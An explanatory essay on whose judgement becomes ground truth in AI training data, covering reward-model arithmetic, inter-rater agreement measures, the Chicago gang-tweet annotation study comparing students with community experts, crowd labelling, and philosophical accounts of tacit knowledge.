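# Whose expertise becomes ground truth when practitioners and credentialed experts disagree

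## How does someone's judgement become ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. For some tasks, developers can get those answers by calculation or measurement. For much of what people now ask AI systems for, such as advice, summaries, medical explanations and contract clauses, developers have to ask human raters which answers are good, and the raters' judgements become the ground truth.

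When a practitioner and a credentialed expert judge the same case differently, someone has to decide whose answer goes into the data. A practitioner's claim to know rests on doing the work, as with a nurse, an electrician, a farmer or a trial judge. A credentialed expert's claim rests on formal qualification or academic standing, as with a professor, a board-certified specialist or someone who writes clinical guidelines. Many people are both, such as a surgeon with a licence and years of operating experience, so it is useful to ask what kind of knowledge is in dispute and who holds it.

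In an invented case, a 78-year-old man who lives alone is going home after ten days in hospital with heart failure. His daughter asks a chatbot what he needs to do in the first week, and the developer shows two candidate answers to two raters. Answer A is long and covers daily weighing, salt, a table of tablets with doses and times, a full list of symptoms, and a follow-up visit. Answer B is a third of the length. It includes two warning signs, the ward's phone number, a question about whether there are bathroom scales in the flat, and advice to take away his old tablets so that he doesn't take them as well as the new ones. A cardiology professor who helped to write the guideline picks A. A ward nurse who has sent hundreds of such patients home, and seen many return, picks B.

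### From the rater to the data

Developers first have to find raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with people's comparisons of their outputs, describes how developers hire annotators themselves or contract with a data vendor, agree on detailed instructions, and then receive the work in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones because they are still working out what they want. For specialised subjects, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) points researchers to recruitment platforms such as Sermo for medicine and Respondent for law. It also advises that raters should not know any automatic grader's verdict or the result the researcher hopes for.

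The instructions can nearly determine the answer to a case before anyone reads it. If raters are told to reward completeness, a nurse who follows the instructions has to choose A. Lambert lists as an open question whether hired raters follow their instructions or fall back on their own values.

Some developers go further and write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another AI model uses to grade each output. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six domain experts wrote rubrics for travel planning and for research and academic writing. Their handbook required every criterion to be a single assertion that a grader could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. "Gives the weight gain at which to call the ward" would qualify, but the nurse's sense that this particular daughter has stopped taking things in would not. Such tacit knowledge, which people act on but cannot fully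 state, is hard to put into any list.

The next step is the label, which is one recorded judgement on one item, such as "answer B is better", "malignant" or "criterion met". Much of the rater's judgement is lost at this step. Raters often mark a preference on a scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but Lambert notes that although early work at Anthropic used eight levels, the developers reduced them to a binary choice for training. A nurse who thinks B might save the man a readmission and a nurse who finds B slightly easier to read then produce the same label.

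When several people have labelled the same item, developers usually want one answer. They can take a majority vote. They can run a Delphi process, in which raters answer in rounds and see the group's replies in between. Or they can use adjudication, in which discussion or a senior person resolves conflicting labels. If one nurse and one professor disagree, there is no majority, so a third rater would decide, and whoever picks that rater has a large influence on the result. Dubois and colleagues also mention that, instead of merging the labels, developers can build a statistical model of all the raters that keeps their individual biases visible.

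### From the data to the model

Finished labels are used in one of two ways. In a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, the labels are the answer key, and a model's score is typically the share of items on which its output matches the key. If the key marks A as the better answer to the discharge question, a system that writes like B loses the mark.

The other use is training, commonly by way of a reward model: a model that developers train on human judgements to score outputs, and whose scores they then use to train another model. The standard version starts from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength p, and suppose that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) turns this into

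P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen more likely. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the developer accepts the nurse's choice of B, but the reward model currently scores A one point higher. The model then gives B a 0.27 probability of being chosen, and the penalty is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the penalty falls to 0.31. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to give high scores to whatever its raters tended to choose.

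The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and no score means "correct". Lambert makes the same point about the data, since the chosen answer is only the better of those shown and all of them may be wrong. The formula also uses a single r for each answer, whoever is judging. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption because annotators' preferences vary.

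A rubric can replace the reward model. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts grade a fixed number of outputs once. The researchers turn those grades into named, weighted criteria and check that the resulting scores rank outputs in the order the experts preferred. An AI judge then gives each new output 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, and the weighted sum is the reward. When a score looks wrong, someone can trace it to the criterion responsible, which is hard to do with an ordinary reward model. But the experts aren't consulted again, so a handful of people's grading decides the reward for every later output.

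### Agreement, and what it leaves open

Before they trust a set of labels, researchers usually report inter-rater agreement, meaning how far raters give the same judgement on the same items. The plain percentage flatters, because two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the usual correction with a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate. Two of them, A and C, produce this table:

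| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of 20, or 0.85. A calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If each handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of them. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

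κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. (Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is similar but adjusts for small samples.) Many researchers interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial"; *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses the scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. With only 20 recordings, the uncertainty here is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.00.

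Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers for danger. They agree that 84 are safe and one is dangerous, but split on the other 15, where one rater flags eight and the other flags the remaining seven. They agree on 85%, as the obstetricians did, but kappa is about 0.04, because two people who seldom flag anything will agree on most answers by chance.

When raters give scores instead of categories, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Suppose the nurse scores three chatbot answers 2, 4 and 6 out of ten, and the professor scores them 4, 6 and 8. The variance between the answers is 4, the variance between the two raters' averages is 2, and there is no other noise, so the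 ICC for absolute agreement is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The ICC for consistency, which ignores a constant difference in harshness, is 1. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies Koo and Li's bands, under which 0.67 is "moderate" and 1 is "excellent". Either rater could be used to rank the answers, but the choice of rater matters if the pass mark is five, because the professor would pass the second answer and the nurse would fail it.

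These numbers measure how often raters agree, and raters can agree and still be wrong. In the obstetric example, the fifth doctor, E, calls 12 of the 20 recordings abnormal, while the other four each call between six and nine abnormal. With E included, the average pair agrees on 73% of recordings and kappa is 0.45; without E, the figures are 88% and 0.75. A developer who wanted clean labels would drop E, but if E is picking up distress that the others miss, this would make the labels worse while raising kappa. We can't tell from the table whether E is right, because it doesn't record how the babies fared. People who trained together can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement reflects their shared training. To find out who is accurate, a researcher needs calibration questions, whose answers are known independently of the raters' judgement.

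### Opinion, written standard, outcome

Those other grounds vary from label to label. The nurse's "B is better" is an opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such preferences as ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because raters work under time pressure with ambiguous instructions and may reward a confident but wrong answer.

A second source is a written standard, such as a guideline, a rubric or a company's list of principles. The rater only judges whether the output fits the standard, and the rater may be a machine. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model reads a written principle and picks whichever of two answers fits it better. Standards make labels easier to repeat, but they still contain their writers' opinions. For example, a clinical guideline typically combines trial results with its committee's judgement on points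 the trials did not cover.

An outcome label comes from what later happened or what someone measured. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer. In the discharge case, the outcome might be whether the man was back in hospital within 30 days. But one man's readmission would be weak evidence about which answer was better. To compare them, a researcher would have to give answer A to several hundred families and answer B to several hundred others. That is slow and expensive, which is much of the reason people like to ask an expert instead.

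Which source can settle a disagreement depends on what the disagreement is about. The nurse and the professor may disagree about a fact, such as whether a gain of two kilos in three days means that fluid is building up. Existing outcome data can settle that. They may agree on the fact but disagree about what works in a given setting, such as whether a 78-year-old man living alone will weigh himself every morning and write the figure down. Outcome data can settle that too, if they come from patients who live as he does. Or they may disagree about what makes an answer good. The professor may think it must include everything medically important, while the nurse thinks it must leave out whatever the daughter won't remember. If a trial found that readers of answer A made fewer mistakes with the tablets and readers of answer B slept better, the nurse and the professor could accept those results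 and still choose different answers. The label is "A" or "B" in all three cases, so the data alone don't show which kind of disagreement the raters had.

### Ground truth as a construction

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argued in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction. The term came from remote sensing, where it meant measuring directly at ground level rather than interpreting images taken from far away, and they think it now makes labels seem more authoritative than they are. Their best example is a mushroom dataset that researchers have used to test classifiers since the 1980s. Its labels, "edible" and "poisonous", come from an Audubon Society field guide. The guide also had a class for mushrooms of unknown edibility, which whoever built the dataset combined with the poisonous ones. That is a sensible precaution for someone about to eat a mushroom, but the dataset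 doesn't record which mushrooms were in the unknown class, and a classifier may be marked wrong for calling a harmless species edible.

Högberg and colleagues find similar choices in direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd votes and synthetic data. For example, a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars includes a crater only if there are images of the spot from before and after the impact, so it misses some new craters. They object to treating an expert either as an oracle who is always right or as a sensor who records without interpreting. Both views are hard to reconcile with the fact that radiologists disagree with each other, and with themselves when they reread the same scan. Högberg and colleagues ask developers to record their choices and, where they can, to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results.

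The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the fact that people make labels does not mean that all the labels they could make are equally good. In one of the paper's own cases, developers trained systems for magnetic resonance imaging on public data that had already gone through undocumented processing. This made the task artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. The drop showed that, for anyone who wants to read new scans, the processed data was a worse construction than the alternative.

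In another of its cases, a classifier of Martian terrain reached 74% accuracy with 14 classes and 92% after the investigators merged them into five. Five classes are easier to tell apart than 14, so the higher accuracy does not show that the coarser labels are truer. Högberg and colleagues rightly say that the choice depends on what the people picking a landing site need to distinguish. The same test applies to the nurse's and the professor's labels. Both are constructions, but if the developer wants to keep patients like this one out of hospital, readmission records can show which label predicts better.

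## Whom do AI developers count as experts, and does the choice change the labels?

Developers make much of the decision about whose judgement becomes ground truth when they choose whom to hire as labellers. If they hire only professors, for example, the data will not show where nurses would have disagreed.

### What makes someone an expert on paper

Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers, most of which they found by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert". They recorded what qualified each expert and what the developers asked that person to do. In 51 of the papers, the developers gave no explicit criteria for expertise. Sometimes a description of the participants implied them, as in a paper whose "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. For 29 papers, Díaz and Smith could not infer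 any definition.

When developers had a basis for calling someone an expert, it was usually education or professional standing, which Díaz and Smith found in 42 papers. Job experience came up less often, 20 times in their main tally. Among the exceptions, one team wanted engineers with more than ten years of experience in machine maintenance, and another asked clinicians to decide simulated sepsis cases from experience rather than from guidelines.

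A search of English-language titles can't show how common this vagueness is across the field. If anything, developers who put the word "expert" in a title should have been more careful than most about saying whom they meant. Díaz and Smith's examples date from 1997 to 2021, so most describe older and narrower systems than today's chatbots. Some recent benchmarks are more explicit. OpenAI recruited physicians for HealthBench and people with several years' experience in the relevant occupation for GDPval.

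The people chosen as experts also have little influence over the task. They took part in more than one stage of development in only 18 of the 112 papers, and they helped decide what the system should predict in only four instances. More often they labelled data or supplied facts. A nurse hired to label data can choose between answer A and answer B, but nobody asks her whether completeness is the right thing to reward.

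Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, found the same pattern in 68 interviews with developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers depended on farmers, radiologists and other domain experts for their datasets, but treated them as data collectors who should carry out repeatable, standardised tasks. They blamed bad data on experts being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and disciplined them. We have only the developers' side, so we don't know how good the fieldwork was. But the developers typecast radiologists, who are highly credentialed, along with the farmers, so a credential evidently helps someone get hired without giving them a say in what the labels mean.

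Developers who buy labels in bulk online seldom know who the raters are. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, analysed interviews with 52 people who had commissioned such work. Students on a research-methods course conducted most of the interviews. The people interviewed had screened workers with entry requirements and short trial tasks, which ranged from reasonable to arbitrary and mostly ignored what the workers knew from their own lives. A trial task can also remove disagreement before the real labelling starts. If the requester marks it against his own answers, a nurse who answers differently fails and never sees the other cases.

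In content moderation, where raters decide which posts break a platform's rules, employers sometimes treat nationality as the qualification. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes how this goes wrong in languages with little digital text. One practitioner interviewed for the paper recalled that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. The company's software for identifying languages was too poor to route the posts to people who did. Another participant remembered a social media company that had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

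### Four people label the same tweets

To find out whether the choice of rater changes the labels, researchers have to give the same items to people with different kinds of knowledge. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues did this in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), using 1,851 tweets with images from 173 people who suggested on Twitter that they had ties to Chicago gangs. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues trained classifiers on the same tweets for *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), which reports that violence outreach workers in the city had approached the team for software to help them step in before online quarrels turned into shootings.

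Raters chose from three codes and ticked all that applied. Aggression covered insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and plans for retaliation. Loss covered grief, trauma, and the death or imprisonment of someone close. Substance use covered drugs such as marijuana, but not cigarettes or alcohol.

A violence prevention organisation in Chicago picked two of the raters for their knowledge of local language and gang activity. One was an African American man in his early twenties who lived in the community, and the other was an African American woman in her late twenties who did outreach for the organisation. Patton and colleagues call them domain experts, but "community experts" is clearer here. Only the woman was a practitioner in the strict sense, since the man's claim to expertise came from living in the community.

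The other two raters, one African American and one white, were women in their early twenties studying for a master's degree in social work. They did not yet have the credential, so the study compares local knowledge with professional training. We can't infer from it how a professor of criminology would have labelled the tweets.

Before labelling, the students learned about the area's geography and gang rivalries, partly from what community experts had told the researchers. They worked through a set procedure for reading a post, its author and the author's contacts, spent a week observing 20 of the users, and then labelled 100 practice posts, which a trainer reviewed. The community experts learned to use the software, but the researchers deliberately did not tell them how to define aggression, loss or substance use, because they wanted the experts' own definitions. The community experts took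 about 48 hours on average to return their labels.

Patton and colleagues measured how closely the raters' labels matched with Spearman's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two raters' labels are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Whose labels | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Community expert 1 and community expert 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
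| Students and community experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Whom the researchers asked made little difference to the labels for loss and substance use. On loss, the students as a pair agreed more with the community experts as a pair (0.84) than the community experts did with each other (0.66). Readers usually need no special expertise to recognise grief in a phrase like "miss you bro" under a photograph.

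For aggression, by contrast, the students marked 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, and the community experts marked 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements between the two groups, a community expert had seen aggression and the students had not. The published percentages imply that about 436 tweets were marked as aggressive by at least one community expert, and that only about 105 of those were also marked by at least one student.

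The students disagreed with each other on 5.7% of the tweets and the community experts on 13.4%, but the lower rate did not make the students more reliable. They agreed mainly because both left the box empty nearly every time. Both students ticked it for only about 18 tweets, whereas both community experts ticked it for nearly 190.

### What the community experts had noticed

Afterwards, a researcher interviewed the community experts about 60 of the tweets, roughly a tenth of those on which raters had disagreed. The woman had labelled one post as loss because she recognised the handmade card in it as the kind that people make in prison and send home. Both recognised a house with a line of people outside as a place that sold drugs. They could also name the people in a drawing, all well-known local rappers who had died. They distinguished "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which signals membership,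 from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang.

Hand gestures account for a large part of the disagreement. The images in 572 tweets showed a hand gesture, and on those tweets the two groups disagreed about aggression 42% of the time, compared with 19% overall. Gestures did not make the students more likely to disagree with each other, because neither student treated them as a sign of aggression. The students disagreed with each other over handguns instead. If Patton and colleagues had hired only students and studied their disagreements, they would have seen that handguns were a concern but would have had no reason to examine gestures.

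Local knowledge also led the community experts to leave some boxes empty that the students ticked, so they were not simply quicker to see trouble. Blandfort and colleagues report that the students saw a raised middle finger as disrespectful, while the community experts saw it as neutral. When the groups disagreed about substance use in an image that contained a joint, it was nearly always the students who had ticked the box.

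The community experts may still have been readier to call something aggressive. Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat is a minor inconvenience for a student but could be fatal to someone a community expert knows. The students may have held back because they feared reinforcing a stereotype about young Black men. If so, some of the disagreement was about how much evidence a label needs, and it might have continued even if the students had known all of Chicago's hand signs.

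The amount of evidence a label needs depends on who will use it. If a teenager's tweet is misread, an outreach worker would lose an afternoon visiting him, but police might arrest him. Patton and colleagues cite a case in New York in which officers misread gestures on Facebook, leading to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* that the Columbia University team decided to share its data with community organisations but not with law enforcement.

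### How far to trust the Chicago result

With only two people in each group, we can't separate what community members know from what these two happened to think. The students' correlation of 0.23 may also be unusually low. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) reports that two annotators labelling a related set of Chicago tweets reached a kappa of 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss before any adjudication. Those were different tweets, and the task did not centre on images, but the result suggests that raters don't inevitably disagree about aggression.

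The groups also had different instructions. The students followed a procedure that made them consider alternative readings of every post, while the community experts used their own idea of aggression. This difference could explain some of the gap, but the study had no third group to test that, such as community experts with the students' training.

In the interviews, the community experts admitted that they had sometimes selected the wrong code by accident, perhaps because they had worked so fast. They also explained their choices only afterwards, and the researchers had picked the tweets because raters disagreed about them. This method is good for finding out what students miss, but poor for estimating how often the community experts were wrong.

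Nobody independently checked who was right. Some of the claims could have been checked, such as whether the rappers were dead or whether the house sold drugs, and the students are unlikely to have known better on those points. Whether a given tweet was aggressive is harder to check. One could ask the person who posted it or look at whether violence followed, but most threats come to nothing, so the absence of a shooting would not show that there was no threat.

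Frey and colleagues describe an earlier stage of the same project, in which two young men who had left gangs served as experts. The researchers doubt that a post always has one right meaning. The two men sometimes gave conflicting interpretations because they had lived different lives. At first, neither man thought of his knowledge as expertise. Both left vital details out of their notes because they assumed everyone knew them, until the researchers had them work alongside people who didn't.

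Even so, the young men could teach the students some of what they knew. They explained that a clapping-hands emoji could mean a shooting and that "lacking" meant being caught off guard, and the students then used both to interpret a tweet that the young men had never seen. The young men also pointed out that an apparent denial of a killing was a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, which the students would otherwise have labeled as aggression. Later, the young men settled some of the students' disagreements by choosing the more accurate of two readings.

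### From the labels to a classifier

When Blandfort and colleagues came to train their classifiers, they had two student labels and two community expert labels for every tweet, plus a tie-breaking label wherever the students had disagreed. They then had to choose a rule for combining them. The number of aggressive tweets in the data depended heavily on that choice:

| Rule for calling a tweet aggressive | Tweets |
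|---|---|
| At least one of the two students marked it | about 124 |
| At least one of the two community experts marked it | about 436 |
| A majority of all raters marked it | 185 |
| Any rater marked it | 457 |

They chose the last rule because the software was meant to select posts for a social worker to review, and they feared that a majority vote would lose important ones. For aggression, this meant largely adopting the community experts' labels, since those experts had marked all but about 20 of the 457 tweets. A majority vote would have removed well over half of those tweets. It would have reduced the number labeled as loss much less, from 397 to 308.

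Blandfort and colleagues measured the classifiers by average precision, which is close to 1 if a classifier ranks nearly all the true cases above the rest. The best systems reached 0.82 for loss, 0.55 for aggression and 0.51 for substance use. Guessing would have given 0.26 for aggression and 0.20 for loss and for substance use. Raters agreed well about substance use, yet the classifier did no better there than on aggression, so disputed labels may not explain the low score for aggression.

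A further experiment helps explain the difference. People had marked by hand which of nine things appeared in each image, including handguns, joints and hand gestures. When the researchers gave a classifier those marks instead of having it recognise the objects itself, it reached 0.72 for substance use but only 0.54 for aggression. This suggests that much of the difficulty with drugs was in recognising what was in the picture, while aggression was hard to classify even with a perfect list of objects. The list had a single entry for "hand gesture", which didn't distinguish a sign thrown up from the same sign thrown down, and nothing in it showed that the man in the photograph was dead.

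Blandfort and colleagues did not train one classifier on the students' labels and another on the community experts', so we can't say how differently the two would have behaved. Díaz and Smith also note that the Chicago work documents a difference in labels but leaves its effect on a model unclear. The only measured improvement comes from a simpler tool. Frey and colleagues used their experts' interpretations to build software that identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the tweets. It was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a general Twitter tool from Carnegie Mellon University, but it was also designed for these particular tweets, which could explain some of the gain.

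Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which tweets the students and community experts would disagree about. With such a model, a developer could have students label everything and send the scarce community experts only the tweets it picks out. After only 50 tweets, the model scored about 0.55 on F1, against a baseline of about 0.25. F1 combines how many of the disagreements a model finds with how many of the disagreements it predicts are real. The model relied on the hand-marked objects, however, so someone would first have to mark the images or build a detector to do it.

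### When are many cheap labels as good as an expert's?

Community experts, like cardiologists, are few and busy, so developers have long hoped to replace them with larger numbers of ordinary people. The classic case for doing so is *Cheap and Fast* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues bought labels for five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. For judging the emotion in news headlines, about four non-expert labels together were as good as one expert's. Díaz and Smith note that the "expert" labels came from existing datasets and that the paper did not specify who had made them.

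Condorcet's jury theorem explains why pooling raters' labels can work. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the others. A majority of three will be right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. One rater misreads a headline and another clicks the wrong box, but they seldom do so on the same item, so the other raters usually outvote the mistake.

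By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority label less accurate if each rater is right only 40% of the time. A majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27%. Extra raters help outvote one person's slip, but they also make it more likely that a mistake most raters share becomes the label.

Community experts marked 436 of the Chicago tweets as aggressive, and at least one student marked about a quarter of those. If the experts were right and each outsider independently recognised a quarter of the aggressive tweets, a majority vote of nine outsiders would catch about 5% of them. Patton and colleagues likewise concluded that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed the importance of hand gestures.

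Cheap labels can match an expert's when each rater already has the relevant knowledge, or can get it from the instructions, and the main risk is carelessness. Much ordinary language work is like this, and models took it over early. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) had raters label tweets about subjects such as content moderation, using a written codebook that explained from scratch what content moderation is. When a few paragraphs contain most of what a rater needs to know, a model given them starts on equal terms with a person. Trained research assistants supplied the reference labels, though, so "outperforms" means that the model's labels were closer than the crowd's to the assistants' labels.

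Hate speech is a harder case because even people who have thought carefully about it disagree. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) cites a study in which the researchers, amateur annotators and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time, mostly because the annotators saw no hate speech where the researchers did. Carelessness alone can't explain agreement that low. We can't tell from the figure whether the researchers were noticing something real or using a broader definition, and more labels from either group wouldn't settle it.

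In such tasks, the result of a majority vote also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) links gaps in representation among crowd raters to unequal protection from posts people perceive as toxic. The raters who best understand a slur's effects may be too few to win a vote, even if they all agree.

Using an AI model to label data doesn't remove the problem. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a shift towards having models write the first label and people check it. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort, so the model's judgement can become ground truth with a person's approval. The review also cites work in which language models consistently underestimated subtle hostility towards disabled people that members of that community had flagged. If both the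 crowd and the model miss such remarks, having one check the other will not help much.

### Should lived experience count as expertise?

Munir and colleagues argue that lived experience is a form of expertise, and that developers wrongly ignore it in favour of certificates or demographic categories such as age and race. They recommend that developers go further than hiring a more varied crowd and give experts from the community concerned a final veto over machine-produced labels. They argue this partly on grounds of justice, because people who will bear the effects of a system should have a say in it. They also make a claim about accuracy, calling epistemic justice (fair treatment of people as knowers) a "functional prerequisite for data validity".

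The argument about justice doesn't depend on who labels more accurately. Disabled people might deserve a say in what counts as an insult to them even if a panel of linguists could predict their answers perfectly. The claim about accuracy does need evidence, and the evidence in the review is thin. Munir and colleagues rest it mainly on Wallace and colleagues (2025), where they say people with direct lived experience were significantly more accurate than paid crowd workers on specialised tasks. But elsewhere they cite the same study for the claim that volunteers do better than paid workers because they care about the task. If the people with experience were also the unpaid volunteers, we can't tell whether their experience or their interest in the task made them more accurate. In their recommendations, they also cite Rothschild and colleagues to support the accuracy claim, but that was an interview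 study about how requesters treat workers and did not compare accuracy.

Other cases in the review support the claim better. Munir and colleagues cite a study of texts simplified for people with intellectual disabilities (Säuberli and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how much such readers understand. They also cite a study of street safety in India, where men's ratings missed risks that women experience. In both cases the label is about the people whom the developer left out. A specialist who has never tested a leaflet on a reader with an intellectual disability is guessing whether such a reader can follow it.

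That reasoning supports a narrower claim than the one Munir and colleagues make. A reader can show whether she understood a leaflet, but she has less authority on how many other readers would understand it. Likewise, a woman can report whether she feels safe on a street, but she has less authority on how often people are attacked there. In Chicago, the community experts' best contributions were specific facts, such as what a sign meant or who had died. Their experience did not obviously make them better judges of how threatening a post must be before an outreach worker should act, although the outreach worker among them could reasonably claim to know more about this from having done the job.

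People with the relevant experience also disagree with one another. Gestures made the two community experts in Chicago more likely to disagree about aggression, even though both could read the signs. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million log entries from five years of volunteer moderation in 24 Reddit communities. It finds that moderators disputed one case in seven, though they knew their communities and the rules well. Disputes often arose where a user's intentions were hard to read, as in trolling, or where moderators differed over how to run the community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that attitudes are also mixed within communities that have reclaimed a slur, so a developer can't learn the community's view by asking one member whether the word is acceptable.

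Credentialed experts disagree too, so none of this is a reason to go back to credentials alone. But it does mean that developers can't treat "someone with lived experience" as a single rater whose label they accept. Munir and colleagues partly accept this, because they want developers to keep the spread of answers and let people argue over difficult cases. They report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and say that only discussion among local experts can resolve it.

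The evidence supports their proposed veto less well. If the Columbia team had given community experts the final say on which tweets were aggressive, it would still have had to choose which of the two experts to ask. One would have labeled about 248 tweets aggressive, and the other about 375.

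## What do practitioners know that a label leaves out?

The Chicago community expert who recognised a prison-made card could only tick "loss" for it, though she could explain the card when a researcher interviewed her. Practitioners find other things they know much harder to put into words. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about why, and the reason matters because developers can get some of this knowledge by asking a better question, but need a different kind of data for some of it.

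### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider some truth and then apply it. Suppose a good chess player tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The poor player memorizes them and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. His teacher could add a maxim about when to apply the others, but the pupil would then need to know how to apply that one, and so on forever. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't consist in knowing more facts.

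He wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and people do extract principles from practice, as Mrs Beeton did for cooking. But he thought those principles were mainly useful to learners. A good cook may also be a poor adviser, since advising takes abilities that cooking doesn't, such as putting what one knows into words.

According to Ryle, people exercise know-how in what they do, and only incidentally in agreeing or disagreeing with what someone else has proposed. But a rater's job is mostly to agree or disagree. The ward nurse's main skill is getting patients home well enough to stay there. When she marks answer B as better, she uses a related skill, judging written advice, and she might be much better at one than the other.

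Ryle also distinguished "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". Someone may have memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley and yet be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way. A benchmark that tests only memorised answers can't distinguish this person from someone who can work it out, but one that includes new problems is more likely to.

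Some later philosophers reject Ryle's distinction. Snowdon (2003) sided with Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who had argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a cyclist knows that a certain way of moving is a way to stay upright. This dispute matters little for labelling. Even if the nurse's skill consists of knowing facts, she may be able to grasp some of them only by doing the work, and she can't record them by choosing "A" or "B".

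### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain why skilled people often can't say what they know. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he distinguished between attending to something and relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on small muscular adjustments that he can't list and may misunderstand. He would ride worse if he attended to the adjustments themselves.

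Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way. In *The Tacit Dimension* he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognize a face by relying on features we can't specify. The British police of his day had a file of 550 pictures of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. He thought the same was true of medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms, but students have to learn at the bedside what the disease looks like.

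Developers can still use knowledge that practitioners can't put into words. A witness who can't describe a face can often still pick the man out of an identity parade, and that choice is a good label even though it leaves out the clues the witness used.

But asking raters to write down their reasons may not recover the clues. Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded it. An expert who writes a rubric from her own account of how she judges may likewise list the wrong criteria, even if her labels are right.

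### Three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi had conflated several kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorted it into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit. He defended the scheme in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers. He says that most skilled work involves all three kinds.

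Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told, like the former gang members who left vital details out of their notes. The nurse's advice about old tablets could be of this kind. If the professor has never heard that patients go home and take both sets, perhaps nobody thought to mention it. A developer can get this knowledge by asking, if somebody knows what to ask.

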